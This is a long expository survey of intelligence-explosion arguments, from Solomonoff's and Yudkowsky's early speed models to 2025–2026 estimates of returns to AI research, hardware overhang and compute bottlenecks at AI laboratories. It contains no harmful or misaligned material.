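Robin Hanson replied the same year in a mailing-list message, *Re: extropians-digest V1 #110* (1996). He objected that computer power is not the same as smartness, and that Yudkowsky had not shown that computer power would double every two subjective years. Another message in the discussion answered that the two didn't need to be the same, because the argument starts with computers about as intelligent as people, and from then on speed would be enough. This deals with the first objection but not the second, because researchers who think a thousand times as fast still have to wait for a factory to make the chip they have designed.

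Two years later, Yudkowsky mostly conceded the second objection. In *Re: Singularity: The Moore's Law Argument* (1998), he wrote that the scenario illustrated positive feedback and "does not describe a plausible situation", because nothing justified an endless series of doublings. But he considered it pessimistic because it left out any increase in intelligence.

*Sustained Strong Recursion* considers what would happen if Intel's engineers had to work with computers from 1998, and says it would be badly wrong to expect their progress to fall to roughly its 1998 level. This suggests that the speed of the tools has had only a modest effect on chip design while people did the thinking. The speed argument needs a much stronger effect, which can appear only when the thinkers themselves run on chips, so the history of Moore's law is poor evidence for or against the argument.

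Ord calls the time from one generation of AI to the next the *generation time*. He shows that growth can reach infinity in a finite time only if the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough. If the generation time has a minimum, however short, this can't happen, no matter how much each generation adds.

Suppose that in Yudkowsky's series no doubling can take less than three months. After four years, the AIs run at 32 times their original speed. After five years, they run at 512 times that speed, which keeps doubling every three months. The three-month minimum therefore stops their speed from becoming infinite but leaves growth that almost anybody would call an explosion. If the minimum were two years, the AIs' own speed wouldn't help at all, and Moore's law would continue as before.

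### Faster or more intelligent

Hutter, an AI researcher known for his mathematical theory of intelligence, looked more closely at Chalmers's distinction between a speed explosion and an intelligence explosion. He imagined AIs living in a simulated world. If faster hardware speeds up both them and their world equally, the only change they notice is that events outside seem to slow down. They live through more history per calendar year but are no more intelligent. If extra hardware only adds inhabitants, individual intelligence stays the same.

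Speeding up only the AIs gives them more time to think about each thing they observe, so they should make better decisions. But they also receive less new information for each hour of thought, and Hutter suspected that there is a limit to how much anyone can do with a fixed amount of information.

Some tasks leave no room for improvement. A program that already plays noughts and crosses perfectly will play no better on a faster computer. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) summarises a related objection by the computer scientist Toby Walsh, that however fast a dog thinks, it will never beat a decent human at chess.

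The obvious reply is that the speed argument doesn't start with a dog. It starts with a machine that can already do research. Human brains have changed little since people used stone tools, yet people with such brains eventually designed computers, so having more time and more thinkers counts for a great deal. Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel, the AI researchers who answered Sandberg's list of possible limits on the IEET website, made the same point with an example. An AI that thought a thousand times as fast as a person could go from a high-school knowledge of physics to the theory of relativity in a day. (Einstein took about nine years, so three days would be closer.)

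What a faster mind can achieve matters more than whether its speed counts as greater intelligence. It can finish sooner anything that a human-level mind could eventually work out, but it can't do what such a mind couldn't do even with unlimited time. Ord argues that models which count artificial workers, as Solomonoff's does, describe a "labour explosion", and that nobody has properly modelled an intelligence explosion yet. He considers these models something like a lower limit, because the AIs could also use their time to become more intelligent.

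Hutter thought an intelligence explosion was implausible on a fixed amount of computing power, even if the algorithms improved. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* takes the possibility much more seriously.

### Hardware overhang

If hardware limits what an AI can do, it matters how much hardware is available when the first human-level AI arrives. Shulman and Sandberg concluded that the amount depends on what had been holding AI back.

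Suppose the software is ready early, and a project can just afford the hardware to run one human-level AI. If computing power per dollar doubles every two years, the same budget will run 32 copies after ten years. The AI's contribution grows quickly but predictably, at the rate hardware improves. Now suppose instead that nobody finds the right software until twenty years later. The same budget will then run about a thousand copies on the first day. The project can use this *hardware overhang* to run more copies, faster ones or larger ones. Anna Salamon (2011), of the Singularity Institute, also expected that if the software arrived after the hardware, AI would run much faster than human speed from the start.

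So someone optimistic about software should expect AI to arrive early and improve at about the pace of Moore's law at first, while a pessimist should expect it to arrive late and suddenly. In *Why early singularities are softer*, Sandberg wrote that it is hard to argue coherently for AI that arrives late but develops smoothly. He considered late AI more dangerous because most societies would be unprepared and there would be little time to make it safe. To avoid this, he suggested developing brain emulation sooner, but noted that emulations would also have an overhang if the neuroscience were slow.

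Loosemore and Goertzel accepted that a shortage of hardware could slow the beginning of an intelligence explosion. If the first human-level AI needed a world-class supercomputer, they thought a massive effort might produce hundreds of such machines in a couple of years, but probably not a million. This would limit one of AI's main advantages, which is that people could copy an expert AI as often as the hardware allowed, whereas they have to train every new human expert from childhood. But Loosemore and Goertzel argued that the shortage would only dampen the early stages, because hardware would keep getting cheaper, allowing more copies, and the copies would help design better AIs and faster hardware.

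This reply is weaker than it sounds, because three hundred supercomputers with one AI on each would add only 300 researchers. Reaching Solomonoff's 10,000 would take about five more doublings, or ten years at one every two years. Loosemore and Goertzel could accept that delay, since they would call even a century-long climb to a thousand times human intelligence an explosion. But then they have shown only that hardware wouldn't stop the process, and it could still be the main limit on its speed. They also argued that if software were too complex for an AI to improve, the AI could develop faster hardware instead, but this fails if hardware is also hard to improve.

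### The overhang today

Shulman and Sandberg assumed that an early human-level AI would need nearly all of its owner's hardware to run. But the hardware used to train a modern AI model can run many copies of it, because training takes so much more computation than running one copy. If a developer trains a model with 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the estimate for Grok 4, in 100 days, the developer's hardware runs at about 6 × 10^19 FLOP/s. If each copy gets 2 × 10^12 FLOP/s, enough for a leading model to produce five tokens a second, the same hardware could in principle run 29 million copies. The real number would be lower, because chips generate text less efficiently than they train models.

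In a more careful estimate for Epoch AI, *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025) concluded that OpenAI had enough hardware for tens of millions of "digital workers", though only on a narrow set of tasks. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that the hardware now being built could support more AI agents than the United States has workers. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* goes further, predicting that by the end of 2027 a leading company could run about a million copies of a superintelligent AI at 50 times human speed with only 6% of its computing power.

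A human-level AI built with current methods would probably have a hardware overhang even if it arrived early, which makes a gentle start less likely than Shulman and Sandberg thought. The main reason for doubt is that a model able to do everything people do might need far more computation for each hour of work. If it needed a million times as much, the 29 million copies would shrink to 29.

### Does twice the hardware do twice the research?

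All these arguments assume that more hardware produces proportionally more useful thought. In Solomonoff's equations, a machine with the computing power of 10,000 brains does the work of 10,000 scientists. Sandberg likewise assumed that an AI's "effective intelligence" is proportional to the amount of fast hardware it has.

In an afterthought to his paper, Solomonoff wrote that a machine with *n* times the capacity should have much more than *n* times the scientific productivity. Two scientists can exchange ideas only through speech and writing, while all the parts of one machine can share everything in detail. He therefore thought his estimate of the hardware needed to match the computer science community was at least three to ten times too high, and probably much more. This would roughly cancel another possible error, since his estimate of the price of hardware equal to one brain might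 be three to ten times too low.

Others expected diminishing returns. Hal Finney, a programmer, doubted in 1999 that knowledge could keep growing in proportion to total computing power. Billy Brown (1999) replied that he thought diminishing returns were a long way off, at least for making faster computers, because there are so many ways to do it.

The straight line that CITP found in chess ratings seems to support Finney, but Ord objects that it depends on the scale. A chess rating is the logarithm of a player's underlying strength, and a gain of 100 points multiplies the odds of winning by about 1.8. Measured by those odds, the programs improved exponentially. Solomonoff's model depends on how much faster a better AI would design chips, which neither scale measures.

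Sandberg's account contains a conflict. He attributed AI's slow progress to research happening in series, so that extra people speed it up very little. The same should apply to copies of an AI, and a million copies would then be worth much less than a million times one copy. Faster AIs would avoid some of this problem because they would finish each step sooner. So hardware that makes a single AI think faster should be worth more than hardware that only runs more copies. Much of the recent growth in computing power has been of the second kind, because graphics chips gain their speed by doing many calculations at once.

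One can add such duplication to Solomonoff's model by raising *c* in his second equation to a power below 1. The table keeps his spending at $10 million a year.

| Doubling the community multiplies the rate of progress by | Time to infinity |
|---|---|
| 2 (Solomonoff's assumption) | 11 years |
| 1.41 | 18 years |
| 1.07 | 66 years |
| 1 | Never |

Duplicated effort therefore delays the explosion, possibly by decades, but doesn't prevent it. The model is more sensitive to a different kind of diminishing returns, in which each improvement in computers is harder to find than the last. With constant spending, the community still becomes infinite if each doubling of computing power per dollar takes less than twice as much research as the one before. If each takes exactly twice as much, growth is eventually only exponential, and if each takes more than twice as much, growth is slower still. Solomonoff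 assumed that every doubling takes the same amount of research, but as Ord notes, keeping Moore's law going has required more and more people and money.

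## Whether software can keep improving on fixed hardware

Solomonoff's explosion depends on chips getting cheaper, so it can go no faster than people or machines can make them. Software can improve without new chips, because an AI that finds a better training method can use it on the machines it already has. If such improvements speed up the search for more improvements, hardware isn't the main limit on self-improvement. The limit is ideas instead if good ones run out faster than AIs get better at finding them.

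In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky asked whether an AI that uses its intelligence to become more intelligent gains enough to make the next improvement come sooner. He called these gains returns on cognitive reinvestment. Drawing on chess programs, human evolution and economic growth, he expected an explosion lasting "months or years, or days or seconds", as Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden quote him in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). Economists have since tried to narrow that range by measuring the returns.

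### More researchers, harder ideas

In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Eth and Davidson use an imaginary AI to explain the problem. It can do every part of AI research and writes one paper a month. After two papers, the software is twice as efficient, so the same hardware can run two AIs. The next doubling takes more papers, because the easiest ideas have already been found. The table compares two cases. In one, each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, and in the other it takes one and a half times as many.

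| Doubling | AIs at work | Papers needed (3× each time) | Months | Papers needed (1.5× each time) | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Third | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |
| Fourth | 8 | 54 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 0.8 |

If each doubling takes three times as much work as the last but the workforce only doubles, doublings take longer and longer and progress fades. If the work grows by only half each time, ideas are still getting harder to find, but progress accelerates because the workforce grows faster than the work. In theory, the doublings then become infinitely fast after eight months.

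The usual measure is the *returns to software research*, or *r*, which is the number of times software doubles when the total research ever done doubles. It is about 0.63 in the first case and 1.71 in the second. The dividing line is 1, where each doubling takes twice as much work as the last and growth is exponential.

Even if returns (*r*) are below one, software can improve a lot before progress fades. If the first doubling takes a month and *r* is 0.7, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software improves about 30-fold in under a year. If *r* is 3, those four doublings take 19, 12, 8 and 5 days.

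The papers example assumes that two researchers always achieve twice as much as one. The standard growth model, which the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 and several people have since applied to AI, drops that assumption:

*dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)*

*A* is the efficiency of the software, *L* is the number of researchers, and *δ* is a constant. The other two symbols stand for the two kinds of diminishing returns:

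- *λ* measures duplication. If it is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only about 1.5 times as fast, because some of them do the same work or wait for each other's results.
- *β* measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If it is 0.5, then once software has doubled, the same researchers improve it at only 71% of the previous percentage rate.

When AIs do all the research on a fixed amount of hardware, *L* is proportional to *A*, because doubling the software's efficiency doubles the number of AIs that the hardware can run. The percentage growth rate is then proportional to *A^(λ−β)*, and *r* is *λ/β*. With the numbers above, *r* is 1.2, and each doubling of software efficiency multiplies the growth rate by 1.5 × 0.71, which speeds up progress by about 7%. If *β* were 0.8 instead, *r* would be 0.75 and each doubling would slow progress by 13%.

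Any *r* above one leads to infinity in a finite time, as does a power above one in Moravec's equation. Ord shows that this comes from the choice of formula. If *dA/dt* equals *A* log *A*, for example, growth is always faster than exponential but never reaches infinity.

### The objection from diminishing returns

The philosopher David Thorstad argued in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that an intelligence explosion would require implausible growth. One of his main reasons is that ideas get harder to find. In 2020 the economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues found that keeping Moore's law going took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, and that research productivity had declined similarly in farming and medicine. Thorstad sees no reason why AI research would be different.

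Defenders can accept all of this, because their model already includes diminishing returns as *β*. Their case depends on how fast the returns diminish, and chips are a bad example for Thorstad. The number of researchers grew 18-fold, or about four doublings, while the number of transistors on a chip doubled about twenty times, so each doubling of effort yielded roughly five doublings of output. Eth and Davidson cite similar estimates for the cost of computing, about 7 over the long run and 5 for graphics chips between 2006 and 2022. Sustaining Moore's law took more and more people because the chips could not do the research themselves.

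Thorstad's objection works better against the assumption that high returns will last. Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that returns diminish more steeply in most fields than in software, and that software may come to resemble those fields. What software can do on a given machine must also have some limit, and *r* has to fall to zero by the time AI reaches it. Eth and Davidson reply that this limit is unlikely to be just above the first AI that can do research, since humans are probably only the first animals clever enough for science, not the cleverest possible. An explosion then depends on whether *r* is still above one when AIs take over the research, and on how long it stays above one.

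### Estimates from past progress

Researchers can estimate *r* before AIs do all the research, by comparing how fast software improved with how fast the number of human researchers grew. Eth and Davidson collected such estimates, most of them from Epoch AI.

| Field | Central estimate of *r* |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Learning from rewards with less data | 1.6 |
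| Solving logical satisfiability problems | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | 4 |

The last figure, 4, is the roughest. It comes from dividing the 28% a year by which the median family of algorithms improved on large problems by the growth in American computing jobs and degrees, which was about 7% a year. Even the estimate for image recognition, which Eth and Davidson consider the most relevant in the table, has a range of 0.8 to 2.4. They then allowed for improvements that these studies miss, such as better prompting and entirely new abilities, and arrived at a best guess of 1 to 4.

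But hardware was also growing in those years, and some of the improvements may have come from running more and larger experiments. The calculation attributes all of them to researchers, so Eth and Davidson reduced their range to between 0.5 and 2 for a world with fixed hardware. An explosion is plausible across much of that range, but the evidence doesn't rule out progress fading.

More recent estimates are similar. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) cite central values of 1.2 to 1.9 from three areas of AI research. They calculate that if *r* stayed at those levels after full automation and nothing else got in the way, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half. The paper's 22 authors, who include OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic's Jack Clark, and the deep learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and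 Yoshua Bengio, call the evidence preliminary and sometimes mixed.

### How big and how fast

Davidson and Houlden then estimated the size of a software intelligence explosion by starting from the figure for image recognition and adjusting it step by step.

| Adjustment | *r* |
|---|---|
| Image recognition, from past data | 1.4 |
| Efficient training also produces more capable models | 2.8 |
| Models also improve after their main training | 4 |
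| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| No larger machines to invent new algorithms for | 1.7 |
| Returns fall further before AIs take over | 1.2 |

The final figure is above one only because of the two upward adjustments, which rely heavily on judgement. Without them, the downward steps would reduce 1.4 to about 0.4. Davidson and Houlden allow for values of *r* from 0.4 to 3.6, and put the chance that it is above one at 60%.

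Their simulation begins when a company replaces each of its human researchers with 30 AIs of equal ability, each thinking 30 times as fast. That is 900 times as much thinking, but they expect software to improve only 8 times as fast, with a range of 2 to 32, partly because of duplicated work and the fixed supply of compute for experiments. In their equations, 30 times as many researchers make progress 2.8 times as fast, and researchers who think 30 times as fast make it 5.5 times as fast. Together these give a factor of 15, but they chose 8 to be cautious.

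They also had to guess how much better software could get. They assumed that the first such AI would need about 10^28 FLOP of training, ten thousand times what they estimate a person's brain performs while learning. Software could eventually learn more efficiently than the brain, since people learn from a small amount of mostly irrelevant material and can't exchange memories directly. They put the total room for improvement at a factor of 10^6 to 10^16, which they call a massive uncertainty.

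Davidson and Houlden estimate about a 60% chance that software improvements alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that they would compress more than ten. For compressing the same amounts into less than four months, their estimates are about 40% and 10%. A year of progress here means a year at the recent pace, with both hardware and software improving. They think 30 years of progress in one year would require a completely new approach to AI, so they are much more conservative than Yudkowsky was when he allowed for days or seconds.

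Most of the speed in the typical case comes from the initial jump. If software improves eight times as fast, a year brings eight years of software progress, which equals four ordinary years of overall progress because they credit software with half the total. The feedback adds little at first, because with their central values each doubling takes 97% as long as the last. So a moderate explosion depends less on whether *r* is above one than on how much faster research goes once AIs take it over. Going much beyond three years requires *r* to stay high.

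Training could slow this down, since a leading model can take three months or more to train. If every generation needed three months, growth could not become infinitely fast, for the reason Ord gave. Eth and Davidson expect this to delay an explosion rather than prevent it. If training becomes 30 times as efficient, for example, a developer can train in a third of the time and use the remaining tenfold gain to build a better model. Companies can also improve an existing model without starting again. When Davidson and Houlden added retraining to their simulation, their main conclusion did not change.

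### Is the feedback already strong enough?

These models start with AIs that can do all the research. Cunningham and colleagues asked in September 2026 whether the feedback could already sustain itself while people still do much of the work. They call acceleration self-sustaining if AI progress speeds up even when the number of researchers and the amount of compute stay the same. In their model this happens if the product of three numbers is more than one:

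1. How much algorithms improve for a given increase in research effort. Algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both grown about threefold a year, so they set this to 1.
2. How much research effort increases when AI becomes one unit more capable.
3. How many units more capable AI becomes when algorithms improve. They measured ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, and got a value of 6.5.

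Only the second number is missing. It must be more than 1/6.5, or about 0.15, for the product to exceed one, which means each extra point on the index must raise research productivity by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so it alone would have had to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

Tripling the efficiency of algorithms adds about seven points to the index. In the past, developers had to triple their research inputs to achieve that gain in efficiency. If AI is to replace that growth in inputs, seven extra points must have the same effect as tripling them. This gives the threshold of about 15% a point in logarithmic terms.

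To estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues used the internal survey in which Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold gain in productivity. They assumed that AI had made no difference in February 2025, when the company's best model scored 16 points lower than Opus 4.8. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, well below the 15% threshold, which would have required roughly a twelvefold gain. METR's survey of technical workers found gains of only 1.4- to 2-fold, or 2 to 4% per point.

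Cunningham and colleagues chose a generous figure for productivity, so the shortfall looks solid, but the threshold is less certain because it assumes that algorithms improve threefold a year. Epoch AI's Anson Ho puts the rate at tenfold, which would lower the threshold to about 7%, and 9% would then be enough. The average could also hide a recent rise. If the whole fourfold gain had come during the last eight points, it would have been 17% a point. Cunningham and colleagues say the figure is probably increasing, and they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

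Their paper provides what is needed for another check, which makes the threshold look harder to reach. Older research suggests that a model one point better is worth 15 to 30% more copies of the old one. But extra copies raise total research effort only in proportion to AI's share of research spending. Even if one point is worth 30% more copies, a company would have to spend about half its research budget on running AI researchers before that point added 15% to total research effort. If one point is worth only 15% more copies, the company would have to spend its whole research budget that way. Nobody outside the companies knows the real share, though OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute used to run coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

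Acceleration could also start and then stall. Suppose two processes use equal amounts of compute and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI cut that process's compute use to zero, the total would only halve. Cunningham and colleagues expect progress to speed up and stall in this way, because AI improves most quickly at work that is easy to check. They also think AI's progress might accelerate at optimising algorithms but not at most other kinds of work.

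### Tadepalli's two conditions

Tadepalli, writing in October, objected to treating AI research as one quantity. In the standard model, enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one, so some number of first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli instead divided research into tasks that AI can do and tasks that only people can do, and concluded that an explosion on fixed hardware needs two kinds of progress:

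- *Capability* is the share of research tasks that AI can do. If it grows too slowly, the human tasks hold everything else up, however cheap the AI's work becomes.
- *Efficiency* is how much research the AI does per unit of compute. If it grows too slowly, a fixed amount of hardware has to cover more and more tasks and does less of each.

Each has its own returns, and both must be above one because high returns in one can't make up for low returns in the other.

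Tadepalli calculated the efficiency returns in the same way as earlier estimates of *r*. The compute that AI needs for a given task has been falling about 2.5-fold a year (0.92 on a natural-log scale), and research staff have been growing about 2.4-fold a year (0.86). Dividing 0.92 by 0.86 gives returns of 1.07.

Tadepalli measured capability by METR's time horizon, which has doubled every 131 days since 2023. Judging by how long METR's tasks take people, each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the research work it couldn't do before. If people still do half the work, one doubling cuts their share to 20% and a second cuts it to 8%. Tadepalli counted only 46% of the growth in time horizons, because the rest came from more training compute.

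How much AI raises research productivity depends on the *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how easily one input or task can replace another. If AI does 90% of the tasks at no cost and nothing can make up for the other 10%, people can concentrate on those remaining tasks, and research becomes at most ten times as productive. With an elasticity of 0.61, Tadepalli's central value, the limit is about 370 times. The same elasticity gives capability returns of 3.45.

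Both central estimates therefore meet the condition, but both are very uncertain. In 200,000 simulations with varied inputs, Tadepalli found:

| Which returns are above one | Share of simulations |
|---|---|
| Both (an explosion) | 49% |
| Only capability | 37% |
| Only efficiency | 7% |
| Neither | 7% |

Tadepalli stresses that the 49% is only the share of simulations that had an explosion, not the probability of one, and that the data are too noisy to support a precise probability. A firmer result is that efficiency was the lower of the two in 80% of the simulations, which makes it the more likely obstacle. None of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth had an explosion, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

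A slight change in method can push the returns for efficiency below 1. If research effort includes compute for experiments as well as staff, it grows faster and the returns fall from 1.07 to 0.80. The choice of efficiency data matters even more. Tadepalli gave half the weight to the falling price of running models, which by itself would put the returns at about 1.4, and a sixth to Gundlach and colleagues' finding that most algorithmic progress works only with growing amounts of compute. In their data, the improvements that don't depend on scale raised efficiency only 2.6-fold in eleven years, which by itself would put the returns at 0.1.

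If that last figure describes what software can do on fixed hardware, there will be no explosion. But Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers may have found so many algorithms that work best on large computers because they expected to have large computers soon. They point out that nobody had much reason to look for algorithms suited to fixed hardware. AIs with no prospect of more hardware would have a reason to look, though nobody knows whether they would find any.

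### Why the two models give different answers

Cunningham and colleagues roughly agree with Tadepalli on the returns to research (their figures are 1 and 1.07), but they differ on how much AI adds to research. Cunningham and colleagues based their estimate on engineers' reports about their work up to early 2026. At 9% a point, making algorithms 1% more efficient raises research effort by only about 0.56%. Tadepalli calculated the long-run effect if recent trends continued, when AI would do nearly all the tasks and a 1% gain in efficiency would raise research effort by nearly 1%.

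On the same scale, the feedback has a strength of about 0.56 in the first model and 1.07 in the second, and it needs to exceed a threshold of one. The models could both be right if the feedback is too weak today but becomes strong enough as AI takes over more of the work. Chan and colleagues expect roughly this, writing that productivity gains have not reached the threshold but that newer systems are probably approaching it.

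The long-run figure has a very small margin, because cutting the efficiency returns by 6% would bring them down to one. The error in any of the data is far larger than 6%. Tadepalli's model also leaves out AIs that choose research directions better than any person, which could make an explosion more likely, and the compute needed for experiments, which could make it less likely.

### What companies and METR measured in 2026

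AI companies have begun to publish figures on their own research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, described in June how the company was handing over more of its AI development to AI. According to Fortune (2026), Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's software, and engineers were producing about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025. Favaro and Clark also compared Claude's research decisions with those of human researchers. Claude models from 2025 made the better decision half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. Chan and colleagues report from later Anthropic figures that the share of research and development work AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March to 26% in August.

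In mid-August, OpenAI's agents did 3.1 days of work for every human workday in its research organisation, according to OpenAI's *The work now within reach*. People still set the priorities and judged the results. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* adds that agents were doing more at several stages of research but rarely did high-level planning.

None of these figures measures how much faster AI is improving. Writing eight times as much code doesn't mean doing eight times as much research, and people who report their own productivity can be badly wrong. In an experiment in early 2025, METR had 16 experienced programmers do 246 real tasks, some with AI and some without. The programmers expected AI to save them time, but it slowed them down. The tools have improved a great deal since then, but the result is still a reason to be cautious about surveys.

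Even a correct figure for staff productivity has to be converted into a rate of progress, because research also depends on compute. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold productivity gain, and the company estimated that doubling its overall rate of progress would take a gain about ten times as large. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* doubts that the staff were four times as productive, and estimates that progress would double if people worked only five times as fast. Davidson and Houlden's equations imply that four times would be enough. The last column below shows how much each conversion would speed up progress for a fourfold gain, if progress rises with a constant power of productivity.

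| Source of the conversion | Gain needed to double progress | Effect of a fourfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson and Houlden | 4× | 2.0× |
| Redwood Research | 5× | 1.8× |
| Anthropic | About 40× | 1.3× |

METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before October 2025 fits the first two rows better. If AI caused 80% of that speed-up, as METR guessed, then AI made progress about 1.7 times as fast. But the measured speed-up depends a lot on where the analyst starts the faster period. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, a blog post about Anthropic's figures for Mythos Preview, reports a 1.9-fold speed-up when that period starts with Claude Opus 4.5, and a 4.3-fold speed-up when it starts one model later.

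In 2025, METR asked forecasters how likely it was that growth in effective compute would triple by 2029. The median expert gave it a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. If METR is right about Anthropic, part of that increase has already happened at one company.

That still doesn't mean the acceleration can sustain itself. AI that makes research 1.7 times as fast has sped up progress once, and the next speedup has to come from the better models that result. Anthropic's staff and computing power also kept growing throughout, so we can't tell from its record whether progress would have sped up without that growth. Fortune (2026) quotes OpenAI as admitting in September that it did not yet know how to reach full self-improvement safely, which is one reason a company might stop before finding out whether the acceleration can continue on its own.

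## Whether research needs more hardware for experiments

Tadepalli's model leaves out the compute needed for experiments, which could slow AI progress because researchers have to train a model with a new method to find out whether it works. Suppose a laboratory has 10,000 chips, and a typical experiment uses 100 of them for a week. The laboratory can run 100 experiments a week, enough for a hundred researchers to run one each. If a million AIs join them, it can still run only 100 experiments a week, so running one for each AI would take about 190 years.

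This is the hardest to dismiss of the modern arguments that hardware limits self-improvement, because it applies even if the AIs cost nothing and are better than any human researcher. Clever AIs would make better use of the 100 slots, but there is presumably a limit to how much anyone can learn from one experiment. Ideas also get harder to find, so once the AIs reached that limit, each improvement would take more experiments than the last and progress would slow.

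### A formula for the bottleneck

Davidson worked through this objection in detail in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He used a formula that economists apply to whole economies, the production function with constant elasticity of substitution (CES):

*Y = [α K^ρ + (1 − α) L^ρ]^(1/ρ)*

*Y* is the pace of software progress, *K* is the compute for experiments and *L* is the amount of research labour. All three start at 1. The weight *α* determines how much compute matters compared with labour, and *ρ* (rho) determines how easily compute and labour can replace each other. The elasticity of substitution is 1/(1 − *ρ*). If *ρ* is 0, the elasticity is 1, and extra labour always increases the pace of progress, but by smaller and smaller amounts. If *ρ* is negative, extra labour can't raise the pace above a ceiling.

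Davidson's example has equal weights, fixed compute and a *ρ* of −0.2:

1. Compute contributes 0.5 to the sum in brackets, however much labour there is.
2. As labour grows, *L*^(−0.2) shrinks towards zero, and so does labour's contribution to the sum.
3. The sum falls from 1 towards 0.5, so *Y* rises towards 0.5^(−5), which is 2^5, or 32.

Even an unlimited number of researchers would therefore make software improve only 32 times as fast as at the start. This ceiling falls to 5.7 if *ρ* is −0.4 (an exponent of −2.5) and rises to 1,024 if *ρ* is −0.1 (an exponent of −10). The table shows how the pace of progress approaches each ceiling.

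| Research labour | *ρ* = −0.4 | *ρ* = −0.2 | *ρ* = −0.1 | *ρ* = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10× | 2.4× | 2.8× | 3.0× | 3.2× |
| 100× | 3.9× | 6.0× | 7.7× | 10× |
| 1,000× | 4.9× | 10× | 18× | 32× |
| 1,000,000× | 5.6× | 24× | 109× | 1,000× |
| Unlimited | 5.7× | 32× | 1,024× | No ceiling |

Researchers at Epoch AI had used this kind of reasoning to argue against an explosion. They cited a 2014 study of American manufacturing by Oberfield and Raval, which put the elasticity between labour and capital at 0.7, or a *ρ* of about −0.4. They concluded that an explosion would end before software became ten times as efficient. Davidson wasn't sure how they got that figure, but he agreed that a ceiling of about six would rule out very fast progress. He had heard of other economic estimates of *ρ* between −1.2 and −0.15, which give ceilings from about 2 to about 100.

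Davidson kept the weights equal throughout, but the ceiling depends heavily on them. If a company divides its research budget efficiently, *α* is the share it spends on compute. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, put that share at about two-thirds for OpenAI. With *α* at two-thirds and *ρ* at −0.2, the ceiling falls from 32 to 1.5^5, or about 7.6.

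A large weight on compute slows progress even when there is no ceiling. If *ρ* is 0 and compute's weight is two-thirds, 1% more labour speeds up research by only a third of a percent. Ho and Whitfill therefore divided their estimates of the returns to software research by three, which took all of them below one. Davidson and Houlden reduced their estimate by only a quarter to account for fixed experimental compute, which left returns of 1.2. A two-thirds reduction would have left about 0.5.

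### What four laboratories did

Factories are a poor guide to AI research, so Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity at AI laboratories. They collected 27 observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, each covering one company in one year.

The method relies on how companies respond to prices. Suppose compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to staff. A company that spends efficiently will then use ten times as much compute per researcher if the elasticity of substitution between the two is one, a hundred times as much if it is two, and the same amount as before if it is zero.

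Whitfill and Wu analysed the data in two ways, measuring the input to research either as compute or as the number of experiments a company could run at the size of its largest models. The table gives the elasticity from each analysis, for the full data and for several checks.

| Data | Compute as the input | Frontier-sized experiments as the input |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
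| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |

An elasticity of 2.58 means that labour can easily replace compute. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

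The same data can support opposite conclusions because compute got cheaper while frontier-sized experiments got more expensive. Suppose compute becomes ten times cheaper, but the largest models need a thousand times as much of it. A frontier-sized experiment then costs a hundred times as much. If a company buys a thousand times as much research compute, it may be doing so because compute got cheaper, or because it can't do without frontier-sized experiments even as their cost rises.

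Whether an explosion is likely depends on which version is right. If the elasticity is above one, software can improve explosively on fixed hardware as long as the returns to research are high enough. If it is below one, an explosion is possible in Whitfill and Wu's model only if human researchers could have caused one alone, a condition they consider fairly implausible.

The estimate for frontier-sized experiments also has a data problem. Whitfill and Wu did not know how much compute each company used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of the company's training compute, the ratio The Information had reported for OpenAI in 2024. This makes the number of frontier-sized experiments the same for every company in every year, so the data can't show whether companies cut back on experiments as they became more expensive. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the estimate could be badly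 wrong.

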